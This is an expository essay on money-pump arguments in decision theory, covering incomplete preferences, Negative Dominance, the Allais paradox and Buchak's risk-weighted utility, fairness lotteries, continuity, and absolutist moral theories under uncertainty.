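The small-improvement test reveals a gap only if we assume that Patricia's preferences are transitive. Suppose she is indifferent between A and B and also between A⁺ and B, but prefers A⁺ to A. The extra $1,000 then doesn't settle her choice between the careers, even though her preferences have no gaps. They violate transitivity instead, like those of the rock climber who could not tell similar peaks apart.

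van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, identify the test as one of three that work by slightly amending an option, and derive the exact rationality conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness. They also argue that the tests need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and that if there is one, it arguably arises only when the preferences are complete. Patricia's case suggests why. If she has a gap, she can choose either A⁺ or B from the three options without preferring anything else on offer. If her preferences are complete, her answers are intransitive, and she has that to explain.

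There is also a dispute about how to interpret someone who won't rank two options. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, discusses someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law and does not want to say that she prefers either or is indifferent between them. Her preferences may be incomplete, or they may be indeterminate, meaning roughly that she has a complete ranking but it is not settled which one. He argued that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete, even if they may be indeterminate. His later book tries to close this gap by arguing that incompleteness is irrational too.

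Many people doubt completeness. The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that it is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). One common complaint is that nobody has an opinion about every possible pair of options. Gustafsson answers that a preference is a disposition to rank two things if one were to compare them. Similarly, a pocket calculator can work out the sum of a pair of numbers without having it stored. This answer covers pairs that Patricia has never considered, but it does not help with the two careers, which she has considered at length.

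### A pump that permits the loss

Suppose Patricia has a contract as an artist (A), and a recruiter will exchange it for a job at a bank (B). The recruiter will then exchange B for A⁻, the artist's contract with a $1,000 fee attached. Patricia prefers A to A⁻ but has a preferential gap between each of them and B. The philosopher Ruth Chang described a pump of this form in 1997.

Patricia does not prefer A to B, so she might accept the first exchange. She does not prefer B to A⁻, so she might also accept the second, and she would then have paid $1,000 to get back the contract she started with. But she could equally well refuse either exchange without acting against a preference. Mr. S., given what he expected to do later, could not have refused the department head's upfront fee without doing so. Gustafsson agrees that Patricia's freedom to refuse makes the scheme a poor one, since the recruiter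 may simply end up having swapped one job for another.

Still, if she accepts both exchanges, she has knowingly paid for something she could have kept for free, which Gustafsson considers irrational. He argues that at least one of her choices must then have been irrational, provided that her preferences and beliefs were not. If no choice was irrational when she made it, she never had a reason to do anything else, and a ban on the whole series could not have guided her.

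Wlodek Rabinowicz has suggested a counterexample to this. Patricia is undecided between two complete rankings, one that puts B above both A and A⁻ and another that puts B below both. Trading A for B is right on the first ranking, and trading B for A⁻ is right on the second. Making both trades is wrong on either ranking, because both put A above A⁻. Gustafsson replies that the example assumes she judges each trade as though it were her last. He thinks a repaired version would still leave her with no guidance when she makes each choice.

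Gustafsson argues that if one of Patricia's choices was irrational, it was giving up A. Once she has the bank job, her only options are B and A⁻. She prefers neither to the other, so taking A⁻ is not irrational. She might reason that taking the bank job was sensible only if she now keeps it, but Gustafsson rejects this reasoning because A is no longer available. He adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person actually goes on to do, so giving up A was irrational even if she would have kept the bank job and paid nothing.

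From this he derives a principle of precaution. Suppose you can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and X⁻, a soured version of X. Unless you prefer Y to X⁻, you should take X. A more general version compares the outcomes that two options, A and B, could lead to without any irrational choices. It rules out A if some outcome of A is worse than some outcome of B, and no outcome of B is worse than any outcome of A.

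A cautious Patricia keeps her artist's contract, and Chang's pump gets nothing from her.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson then uses this caution against her. Let A⁻⁻ be the artist's contract with twice the fee, and B⁻ the bank job with a fee attached. All the fees are too small to settle any choice between the two careers. Patricia starts with A and knows she will get up to four offers.

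| Offer | If Patricia accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A⁻ for A | She ends up with A⁻ | She gets offer 2 |
| 2. A⁻⁻ for A | She ends up with A⁻⁻ | She gets offer 3 |
| 3. B for A | She ends up with B | She gets offer 4 |
| 4. B⁻ for A | She ends up with B⁻ | She keeps A |

At the last offer she has a gap between A and B⁻, so she might choose either. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave her with B⁻, which is worse than B, and it cannot leave her with anything she prefers to B. By the principle of precaution, she accepts B. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between A⁻⁻ and B. She has a gap between these as well, so she might choose either.

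So if she refuses the first offer, she might end up with A⁻⁻ or B. A⁻⁻ is worse than A⁻, and she does not prefer B to A⁻, so by the principle of precaution she accepts A⁻ and pays the fee, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all four offers.

Refusing the second offer is not irrational by this reasoning, so the trading could in principle continue past it. Gustafsson nevertheless uses a proof like the one for Mr. S. to avoid assuming that Patricia trusts herself after a mistake. If she could reach the fourth offer without an irrational choice, she might choose A or B⁻ there, which would make it irrational to have refused the third. So she cannot reach the fourth offer without an irrational choice. If she could reach the third without one, she would accept B there and might accept A⁻⁻ at the second, which would make it irrational to refuse the first. So she cannot reach the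 third that way either. If she could reach the second without an irrational choice, refusing there would have to be irrational, and she would accept A⁻⁻. But then she should have taken A⁻ at the start, since it is the same contract with half the fee.

The argument depends mostly on the principle of precaution, which can require odd choices. Suppose Patricia is nearly certain that she would keep A at the last offer. Refusing B at the third offer would then almost certainly give her A, which she does not rank below B. Yet the principle requires her to take B because of the tiny chance that she would choose B⁻ instead of A. This would make sense if she were indifferent between A and B, because even a tiny disadvantage breaks a tie. But when there is a gap between A and B, a tiny disadvantage need not decide the choice.

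Gustafsson considers a similar objection, in which the agent is certain that she would follow some rule for choosing when she prefers neither option. He replies that his derivation of the principle assumes nothing about her confidence, so her certainty should not affect it. The objection works only if breaking her rule would be irrational, and he sees that claim as a challenge to the premise that only open options matter.

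### Remembering what one has turned down

Resolute choice did little to help Mr. S. because his plans required him to act against his preferences, but Patricia can plan without doing so. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, disputing a claim about how advanced AI systems must behave, proposed a policy for agents with gaps, under which an agent never chooses an option it ranks below one it has already turned down.

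In Chang's pump, Patricia may exchange A for B, but will then refuse A⁻. In the Precaution Money Pump, once she has refused A⁻, she will not take A⁻⁻, and if she refuses B, she will not take B⁻. Refusing the first offer therefore leaves her with either A or B. She prefers A to A⁻, and she does not rank B below A⁻. If she can count on herself to follow the policy, the general principle of precaution now requires her to refuse to pay the fee.

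Thornley also proved that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows all the offers in advance, and uses backward induction. Suppose Patricia has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. Since she looked ahead, she would have turned down X only if at least one of Y and Z was not worse than X. Now suppose the policy forbids Y, because Y is worse than X, and leaves her with Z even though she prefers Y to Z. Then X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, so by transitivity X ≻ Z. Both remaining options are then worse than X, so she would not have turned X down. The same reasoning extends to longer series of offers.

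The proof fails without these assumptions. If Patricia swaps A for B and the bank unexpectedly collapses, she may have to choose between A⁻ and A⁻⁻. Both are worse than the contract she turned down, so the policy forbids both. Transitivity matters too. If Mr. S. follows the policy in the Upfront Money Pump, then after refusing A⁻ he must refuse B, which he ranks below it, and after refusing B he must refuse C. He keeps A and his money, but only by acting against his preference for C over A.

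Following this policy need not complete a person's preferences, because her choices depend on which options she has already turned down. After giving up A for B, Patricia will always choose B over A⁻, just as she would if she preferred B. But if she had given up B for A instead, she would refuse to go back to B⁻, and if she had never turned down A, she could take A⁻ in place of B. Her choices would look like those of someone with complete preferences only after she had turned down a wide range of options, which might never happen.

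Gustafsson replies to such policies as he did in the case of Mr. S., by arguing that once Patricia holds B, her earlier chance to keep A is a sunk cost. He also thinks that she would regret the wrong choice if she blamed the second exchange, because there she gave up B, which she does not prefer to A⁻. She gave up A, which she does prefer to A⁻, in the first exchange.

This reply is weaker against Patricia than it was against Mr. S., because his preference for C counted against keeping to his plan, and she has no preference that counts against keeping to hers. She must choose between B and A⁻ somehow, and if she may toss a coin, it is hard to see why she may not consult her memory.

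Gustafsson can answer that the policy is then merely one acceptable way to choose, like the coin. If it would not be irrational for Patricia to take A⁻ when she holds B, his premises still imply that giving up A was irrational, whatever she planned to do afterwards. A defender of gaps has to say either that she would be irrational to break her policy or that a series of choices can be irrational when no single choice is. Those who think that only the options still open to her matter will find both hard to accept. For everyone else, the policy lets Patricia keep her gaps without losing money, and the pump shows at most that she would be unwise to choose without the policy.

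### A coin toss for two people

Some arguments against gaps compare lotteries and involve no trades, so a policy about past refusals does not help with them. Suppose a fair coin will decide Patricia's career, and she can choose between two arrangements. The first gives her A⁺ on heads and B⁺ on tails, where B⁺ is the banker's life with a small bonus. The second gives her B on heads and A on tails. However the coin lands, she does not prefer the first arrangement's outcome to the second's. But the first gives her the same chance of each career with a bonus added, so it seems clearly better.

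The puzzle comes from a paper by the philosopher Caspar Hare. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that comparing the lotteries only one side of the coin at a time is a mistake. They defend a weaker rule, which Lederman had introduced as Negative Dominance. Under this rule, one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. This allows Patricia to prefer the arrangement with the bonuses, since A⁺ is better than A.

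Even the weaker rule causes problems when two people are involved. Suppose Patricia's brother faces the same two careers, and a single coin toss will decide which career each of them gets.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Patricia gets A, her brother gets B | Patricia gets B, her brother gets A |
| Lottery 2 | Both get A⁺ | Both get B |

Lottery 2 seems better because each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but in Lottery 2 the artist's life comes with an extra $1,000. Tarsney and colleagues rely here on a principle they call Personal Good. Under this principle, a lottery is better overall if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones, provided nobody's chance of existing changes.

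But if the two careers are incomparable, a world with one artist and one banker seems incomparable with a world with two artists or one with two bankers, and a slight raise for the artists should not change this. In that case neither result of Lottery 2 beats either result of Lottery 1, and by Negative Dominance Lottery 2 cannot be the better choice. Someone who believes that the careers are incomparable has to reject one of these two principles or dispute the comparisons between worlds.

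One might object to the comparisons that if both siblings get A⁺, instead of A for Patricia and B for her brother, she is better off and he is not worse off, so this outcome must be better. But the rule behind this objection leads to a loop. Take four outcomes, writing Patricia's life first: (A, B⁻), (A⁻, A), (B, A⁻) and (B⁻, B). Each is better for one sibling than the next and not worse for the other, and the last compares with the first in the same way. The rule must therefore require that everyone is at least as well off, not just that nobody is worse off. Patricia's brother does not meet this requirement, because he is not at least as well off with A⁺ as with B.

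The argument also applies to views about population. Some philosophers hold that adding a person whose life is only slightly good makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good, and they can use this view to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose the banker's life in the table is replaced with never existing, and A is a slightly good life. In Lottery 1, exactly one of the two people exists. In Lottery 2, either both exist, with slightly better lives, or neither does. Each person has an even chance of existing in both lotteries and would have a better life in Lottery 2 if they existed, so the same conflict arises.

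The argument also applies to pluralists who hold that individual lives are always comparable and that incomparability arises only between social values such as total welfare and equality. Tarsney and colleagues replace the siblings with two groups, and the careers with two ways of distributing welfare that trade these values off. The argument then works as before if exchanging one distribution for the other always produces incomparability, whatever happens to everyone else.

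They think that a believer in incomparability would most naturally reject Negative Dominance. Rejecting it suits people who understand incomparability as indeterminacy between complete rankings. If we add up the value of the siblings' lives and average over the coin toss, Lottery 2 is better on any fixed exchange rate between the two careers. Only the exchange rate is unsettled, and it doesn't affect which lottery is better. One could also reject Personal Good. Some egalitarians already do, but for a reason unrelated to incomparability, which is that Personal Good leaves no separate place for equality between the lives that people end up with.

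### Preferring a gamble to all its results

Lederman shows that Negative Dominance also creates a problem for a single person. Lederman's example is about a consumer with apples and oranges, but the same numbers work for the planner who cares about welfare and liberty. A reform has an even chance of raising welfare by 4 points and reducing liberty by 2, or of reducing welfare by 2 and raising liberty by 4. On average it raises both by 1. The planner would prefer a sure gain of 1 point in each to leaving things as they are, so if she values the reform at its average, she prefers the reform too.

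However, she does not prefer either result to the status quo. The result that favours welfare is worth 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.2 if welfare has a weight of 0.3, and 2.2 if it has a weight of 0.7. The result that favours liberty is worth 2.2 at the first weight and −0.2 at the second. The average of the two results is 1 whatever the weight. By Negative Dominance she should not prefer the reform, since neither of its results is better than what she has. As Lederman puts it, "the consumer will not take the lottery home with them", but only one of its outcomes.

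Lederman's main result is that, given some natural constraints on where the gaps fall, Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom itself, so the problem doesn't depend on valuing lotteries at their average. This matters because most theories of incomplete preference drop completeness but keep the other standard axioms, including independence. They typically represent a person by a set of utility functions, much as we represented the planner by a range of weights.

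The conflict arises only because a compromise between two results can be better than the status quo even when each result is incomparable with it. Here the halfway point is a gain in both welfare and liberty, which any pluralist should welcome. Lederman argues more generally that the same pattern will appear for anyone who treats two values alike and cannot weigh a gain in either against a loss in the other.

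Lederman keeps Negative Dominance and develops a consistent theory with a weaker form of independence. The planner would then not have to back a reform if she already knows she will not prefer its result. But suppose she expects a hundred such reforms, each settled by its own coin toss. If she adopts them all, welfare and liberty will both rise as long as each kind of result comes up at least 34 times, which has a probability above 99%. Negative Dominance allows her to prefer the whole package, because some of its outcomes are better than the status quo. Yet if she considers the reforms one at a time and keeps the status quo whenever she does not prefer the change, she will reject them all.

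A planner who keeps independence instead can accept each reform, because each does better on average on every exchange rate she takes seriously. She then has to grant that a gamble can be better than the status quo even if none of its possible results is better. That seems easier to accept when there are many reforms than when there is only one. Gustafsson's money pump for independence cannot settle the choice between the two planners, because it assumes that their preferences are complete.

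## Do money pumps rule out risk aversion, fairness and absolute prohibitions?

The planner with a hundred reforms had gaps in her preferences, but people who can rank every option may violate independence too. Some do so because they care about avoiding the worst result, others because they would rather toss a coin than choose who gets something. People who refuse to do certain things, whatever the benefits, may violate continuity instead.

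### A sure million

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described four lotteries that have been a problem for expected utility theory ever since. One of a hundred numbered tickets will be drawn, and the prizes are as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
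| L4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 because L1 makes them rich for certain. But they prefer L4 to L3 because they will probably win nothing either way, and L4 offers a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize.

Tickets 12–100 give the same prize in L1 as in L2, and the same in L3 as in L4. On the other eleven tickets, L1 is the same as L3, and L2 is the same as L4. Both choices therefore depend on whether $1 million for certain is better than ten chances in eleven of $5 million. Independence requires the same answer both times, since it should not matter what the other 89 tickets pay. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring L1 to L2 means that

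u($1M) > 0.10 · u($5M) + 0.89 · u($1M)

and so 0.11 · u($1M) > 0.10 · u($5M). Preferring L4 to L3 means exactly the reverse.

Expected utility theory allows people to be cautious with money. Someone for whom $5 million is less than 1.1 times as valuable as $1 million can choose L1 and L3. The theory only rules out giving extra weight to certainty.

Suppose Clara has the Allais preferences and holds L4. The organisers first announce whether the number drawn is above 11. If it is, she gets nothing. Otherwise, she has ten chances in eleven of winning $5 million, and a dealer will offer to exchange her ticket for a certain $1 million. Suppose she would accept, because she likes certainty. Unless she prevents the offer, she therefore has an 11% chance of $1 million, which is L3. She prefers L4 even with a small fee attached, so she pays the dealer before the draw to stay away. She could have kept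 L4 for free by refusing to pay the fee and then turning down the exchange.

This is Gustafsson's pump for independence. If Clara would rather gamble at the second stage, the dealer can use the other pair of lotteries. Clara now holds L1, and if the number is 11 or lower, the dealer will offer to swap her $1 million for a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. She would accept, which turns L1 into L2. Because she prefers L1 to L2, she pays to prevent the offer.

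Clara might be indifferent between the million and the gamble, but Gustafsson has another pump that works whatever she prefers at that stage. A fair coin will give her L3 on heads and L2 on tails. After the toss, the dealer will charge two dollars to exchange L3 for L4, or L2 for L1, and she would accept either offer. Before the toss, he offers not to propose an exchange if she pays him one dollar. With or without the exchanges, she has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. She is therefore choosing between paying one dollar and paying two for the same chances, so she pays one, although she could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

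Unlike Gustafsson's full argument for independence, these pumps against Clara do not rely on completeness or transitivity, though they still assume that only open options matter.

The coin-toss scheme can also get people who dislike unknown odds to pay one fee to avoid paying two. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", choosing the known odds each time. A coin toss between the two bets they prefer gives them exactly one chance in two of winning, and so does a coin toss between the two they reject.

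### Buchak's defence

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that Allais's subjects need not be irrational. On her view, a rational person may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst outcome is. Expected utility theory does not allow this, because it assigns a value to each outcome separately and then takes the average.

Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a third element to probability and utility. This is a function r that measures how much weight a person gives to a chance of doing better. If a gamble's outcomes are x₁, x₂ and so on, from worst to best, its value is

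u(x₁) + Σ r(Pᵢ) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)]

Here Pᵢ is the chance of getting at least xᵢ, and the sum starts from the second-worst outcome. The calculation starts with the utility the person is sure to get, then adds each possible improvement weighted by r(Pᵢ). The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility, while r(p) = √p makes a person risk-seeking.

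A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so a one in two chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement's full value. Suppose she assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to nothing, $1 million and $5 million. L1 is worth 1, and L2 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. L3 is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and L4 is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. She therefore prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, which are the Allais preferences.

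She can still be money-pumped. If the number drawn is 11 or lower, she values ten chances in eleven of $5 million at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she would trade the sure million for it. She foresees this while she holds L1, and would give up almost 1% of the million's utility to avoid an offer she knows she would accept.

She could instead plan to keep the million and stick to her plan. Gustafsson cites Buchak among those who discuss following a plan even when one would prefer to abandon it, and he raises the same objections as in the case of Mr. S. Sticking to the plan seems a little better as a reply here, because Buchak's agent ranks one complete plan above all the others and Mr. S. did not. But when the time comes, she still has to turn down a gamble she prefers.

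Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, give up a different assumption. The first pump assumes that Clara treats an 11% chance of reaching the second stage and then taking $1 million as equivalent to L3. But if she wants to eliminate risk, it may matter to her whether she chooses before or after the announcement. Once she knows that the number is not above 11, she can guarantee herself $1 million. She may therefore welcome the dealer's later offer and refuse to pay to prevent it, even though she would choose L4 over L3 if she had to choose before the draw.

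This keeps Clara from losing money, but two arrangements with the same chances of the same prizes may then differ in value because of when she learns something. It also works only for people who would take the sure million at the second stage. The agent with r(p) = p² would gamble at that stage, so she cannot say she is waiting for a chance to eliminate the risk.

A more damaging reply to Buchak does not involve trades. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) argues that her theory applies to complete outcomes, which include everything a person cares about, whereas the Allais prizes are only sums of money. A million dollars may lead to a contented life or to years of lawsuits with relatives, so L1 is a gamble between many possible lives and does not guarantee a good result. The paper finds that the model in Buchak's book favours risk instead of avoiding it when the lotteries are described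 in full in one natural way. Buchak offered two answers, and *No escape from Allais* (Thoma and Weisberg 2019) lists technical and philosophical problems with both.

If they are right, it may still be rational to give special weight to the worst case. But the Allais preferences were supposed to show that this is reasonable, and the theory may not support those preferences once we describe the lotteries properly.

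### One treat and two children

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection, to John Harsanyi's utilitarian theory. Suppose two people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided. Many of us would rather toss a coin than just give it to one of them, because the toss gives both a chance. Expected utility theory does not allow this preference if outcomes are described only by who gets the thing. If both outcomes have a utility of 1, the coin toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, so it cannot be better than either.

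Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that chances have diminishing marginal value, so a half-chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. If the good is worth 1 to each person and a half-chance of it is worth 0.6, tossing a coin between two people provides 1.2 in chances, while giving the good to one of them outright provides only 1.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, turned this preference into a puzzle about sequences of choices. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. She decides that heads means Abigail, and the coin lands heads.

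She can now give Abigail the treat or toss again. If only the options still open to her matter, this is the same choice she had at the start, when she preferred tossing to giving Abigail the treat. So she should toss again, and again after the next toss. If each extra toss uses up a crumb of the treat, and tossing is worth more than a crumb to her, the treat will gradually disappear.

Machina answers that she should remember the first toss. Benjamin had his chance, even though he lost, and now that the coin has landed heads, she prefers to give the treat to Abigail. Machina thinks a risk someone has already borne can still matter to what they should do next, so he rejects the premise that only the options still open count.

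Gustafsson thinks we can explain the mother's choice without giving up that premise. She evidently cares about fairness, and if it is rational to care about it, Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from her getting it without one. The toss lets the mother give Abigail the treat fairly, which she couldn't do before, and she then has no reason to toss again. Her preferences, so described, fit expected utility theory, so whether she is a counterexample depends on when fairness may count as part of an outcome.

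Bradley and Stefánsson add that a second toss would make the procedure unfair. If the mother tosses again after heads but would have stopped after tails, Benjamin has a three-quarters chance of getting the treat and Abigail has only a quarter. This explains why the mother should refuse if Benjamin asks for another toss. This explanation does not apply if she would toss again however the coin landed, because the children would still have equal chances and the second toss would only waste crumbs.

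Their example with three people is harder. The mother can give a whole treat to Robbie, or toss a coin to decide whether Bobbie or a third child gets a slightly smaller one. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. But suppose she can still give Robbie the whole treat after the toss. If only the remaining outcomes matter, she will, because his treat is bigger. If she foresees this, she has no reason to toss the coin unless she can pay someone to stop her from changing her mind.

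Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, because people do manage to use coins to treat each other fairly. They argue that the toss gives both children a benefit, which the mother would take away if she ignored the result. She therefore has a reason to keep to her plan after the coin lands, and she knows beforehand that she will have it. This defence is more convincing than the answer Mr. S. could give, because the plan gave the children something that matters to them. It is less plausible for Clara because, as Bradley and Stefánsson say, having already survived an 89% risk of winning nothing does not change the risk she can eliminate now.

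Many people do the equivalent of tossing again. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) asked subjects to divide lottery tickets between two equally deserving households. One household already held ten red tickets, and the subject had ten blue ones to allocate. Most subjects gave all the blue tickets to the other household, which made the chances equal. But after learning that the winning ticket was blue, most preferred to divide the blue tickets equally. This policy gives the household with the red tickets a 75% chance of winning, since it wins whenever a red ticket is drawn and half the time when a blue one is.

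About 40% of subjects preferred to commit themselves, while about 30% preferred to remain free to change the allocation. The people most likely to change it also tended to prefer staying free. Some of those who chose commitment may just have wanted to avoid answering twice. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is to follow a simple rule of equal treatment and apply it afresh at each stage. If so, these people do not regard their later choice as a mistake, though it undoes the equal chances that their first choice was supposed to secure.

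### The price of a tiny chance

In exact terms, continuity requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Gustafsson's example is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any chance of death for the second bar. (In practice, people cross busy roads for candy.)

Suppose this person has two candy bars and a one in a trillion chance of sudden death, and she thinks this is worse than having one bar and no risk. If the second bar is worth ten cents to her, she will pay ten cents to remove the risk. She would pay at least that much to remove any risk above zero, even one a trillion times smaller.

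The other pump works on someone who prefers any chance of a great good, however small, to the certainty of a lesser good. Huemer discusses the view, suggested by Parfit, that no quantity of lesser benefits can make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. A donor might likewise think that a new masterpiece would be better than any amount of relief for people whose lives are barely worth living. She would then spend a fixed sum on a minuscule chance of producing one rather than give it to the poor. Almost anyone might produce a masterpiece with enough training and a salary, so paying for art lessons could use up all the world's charitable donations.

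Gustafsson calls this only almost a money-pump argument because neither person pays for something they could have kept for free. The first gets rid of a risk, and the donor gets a chance she did not have before. To show that they are irrational, Gustafsson needs a further principle that forbids paying an exploiter a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of making a difference. He finds this principle compelling, though perhaps less so than the ban on paying for nothing.

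A pump with a sure loss is not always available. Someone might compare lotteries by their chance of the worst outcome, then by their chance of the next worst if those are equal, and so on. Gustafsson notes that a rule of this kind can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence while violating continuity, and that no money pump can force a sure loss on someone who follows it.

One might also defend the donor by saying that a masterpiece is infinitely better than poverty relief, so even a tiny chance of one is worth the money. Gustafsson answers that she should then pay any finite sum for an arbitrarily small increase in that chance, which seems fanatical. But he concedes that infinite differences in value may justify such behaviour, and concludes that the argument is compelling only if the person has no rational preferences of that kind, so someone who believes in infinite differences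 has little reason to accept it.

### Punishing the innocent

Absolutist moral theories hold that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. This view is clear enough when we know whether the person is innocent, but in practice we are rarely certain.

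In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) discuss a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and we are not sure whether he is causing the danger on purpose. Huemer prefers an example about criminal trials, because many absolutists would allow the shooting even if the skier meant no harm.

An absolutist judge who refuses to convict if there is any chance that the defendant is innocent would convict nobody. She also violates continuity if she prefers convicting only the guilty to convicting nobody, and convicting nobody to punishing an innocent person, because no chance of innocence is small enough for her to accept. She might instead apply the prohibition only when she is certain that the defendant is innocent, but she is almost never certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply.

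A threshold seems more sensible. Suppose the judge may never impose more than a 5% risk of punishing an innocent person, but may accept smaller risks for a good enough reason. She has two defendants, each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent, and convicting either would do a great deal of good. Each conviction is below the threshold. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so she may not convict both. This looks paradoxical, because she may convict each defendant whether or not she convicts the other.

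The judge could say that her first conviction uses up most of the permitted risk, so she may convict the second defendant only if the chance of innocence is about 1% or less. Huemer objects that the standard of proof would then depend on whom a judge or jury had convicted before. Even if a court accepted only a 0.005% chance of innocence in each case, a thousandth of the threshold, the total risk would exceed 5% after little more than a thousand convictions. Over a million convictions, we should expect about fifty innocent people to be punished.

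The absolutist's best reply is probably that each defendant has a right not to face more than a 5% risk of unjust punishment. The judge respects this right in both trials, so she may convict both defendants, even though the chance that at least one of them is punished unjustly is above 5%. This fits the idea that rights protect particular people rather than limit the total amount of injustice in society.

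Huemer replies with a case set in a just war, with the threshold at 10%. A soldier can end the war, and save many more lives than he takes, in one of three ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building that holds 500 people, with a 10% chance that they are all innocent and a 90% chance that they are all combatants. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it. Only the shooting imposes a risk above 10% on any individual, so the rule forbids it and allows the other two.

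An absolutist could add a second rule against any single act that is too likely to violate somebody's rights. That rule would forbid destroying a city, but the soldier would still have to bomb 500 people rather than shoot one. The rule would also bring back the problem of the two defendants if a pair of convictions, or a policy of convicting people, counted as a single act.

Another reply appeals to intentions. The judge intends to punish the guilty, and she does not intend her mistakes, even if she knows she will make some. Absolutists often draw a similar distinction between bombing civilians deliberately and killing them as a side effect of attacking a military target. Huemer answers that this does not settle what to do when someone intends to harm a particular person who may be innocent. The judge intends to punish this particular defendant, whatever she hopes about his guilt, so she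 still needs to know how sure of his guilt she must be.

Absolutists could also ignore sufficiently small chances of wrongdoing, which Barrington (2022) calls discounting in *Deontological decision theory*. This would stop the judge from paying a fixed price to remove ever smaller risks. But if she ignores those risks completely, she violates independence instead, because independence requires her to prefer no chance of punishing an innocent person to a tiny one. She also has to decide whether to assess a thousand small risks separately or add them up first.

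Huemer's own solution is to give every moral reason a finite weight and multiply it by the chance that the reason applies. Suppose that punishing an innocent person is as bad as losing 100 units of some good, and each conviction does 5 units of good. A 4% chance of innocence then counts as a loss of 4 units, so the judge may convict either defendant. Convicting both counts as a loss of 8 units and does 10 units of good, so she may do that too. But with these weights she should also convict a man she knows to be innocent if it would do more than 100 units of good, which Anscombe thought nobody may ever do.

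## Can someone who rejects the argument be given a reason to change?

An absolutist judge can see exactly what bad consequences her prohibition has and keep it anyway, and people can respond to money pumps in the same way. Take the planner who ranks A+ above A, Z above A+ and A above Z, where A is the small utopia and Z is the huge population of barely worthwhile lives. Suppose she has followed every step of Gustafsson's argument and agrees that a dealer could arrange offers that lead someone with her preferences to pay for nothing, but she would still rather keep her three judgements than drop one. She already understands the pump, so explaining it again would be pointless.

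What else we can tell her depends on what the money pump is supposed to show. On the incentive reading, it is a warning that she will lose money unless she changes her preferences. On the symptom reading, the loss only reveals a fault that her preferences have whether or not anyone exploits it. Gustafsson takes the symptom reading, which is why he calls the likelihood of ever meeting a money pump "irrelevant".

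People can easily slide from one reading of the argument to the other. In Carlsmith's dialogue with a person who accepts circular preferences, he first warns her that she will lose money. When she estimates that the losses will be small, he asks what she is even doing with her life if her preferences go round in a circle. She answers that she thought the argument was supposed to be about not burning money. She is right that he has changed the subject, and his new complaint needs its own defence.

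### What the money is worth

If the pump is a warning, the planner can work out how much she would save by heeding it. Suppose a surprise offer leads her round a loop once every five years and costs her $50 each time. Removing the loop would save her $10 a year. Carlsmith remarks that someone who wanted more money or influence might do better to practise public speaking, or go for a jog, than to sort out her views on population.

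He also thinks clear cases are rare outside philosophy. In a clear case, the planner ends up exactly where she started, with less money, and has learned nothing that would justify the detour. If she ends up with something different, she can say she got something for her money. Someone who already accepts circular preferences has no reason to count that as a loss.

A currency trader whose prices formed a loop would be in a worse position. Suppose she will exchange dollars for euros, euros for yen and yen for dollars at rates that cost her 1% each time round. After a hundred rounds, which other traders could complete in an afternoon, she would have about 37% of her money left. She has an excellent reason to correct her prices, and she would give up nothing she values by doing so, because she never cared about the prices for their own sake.

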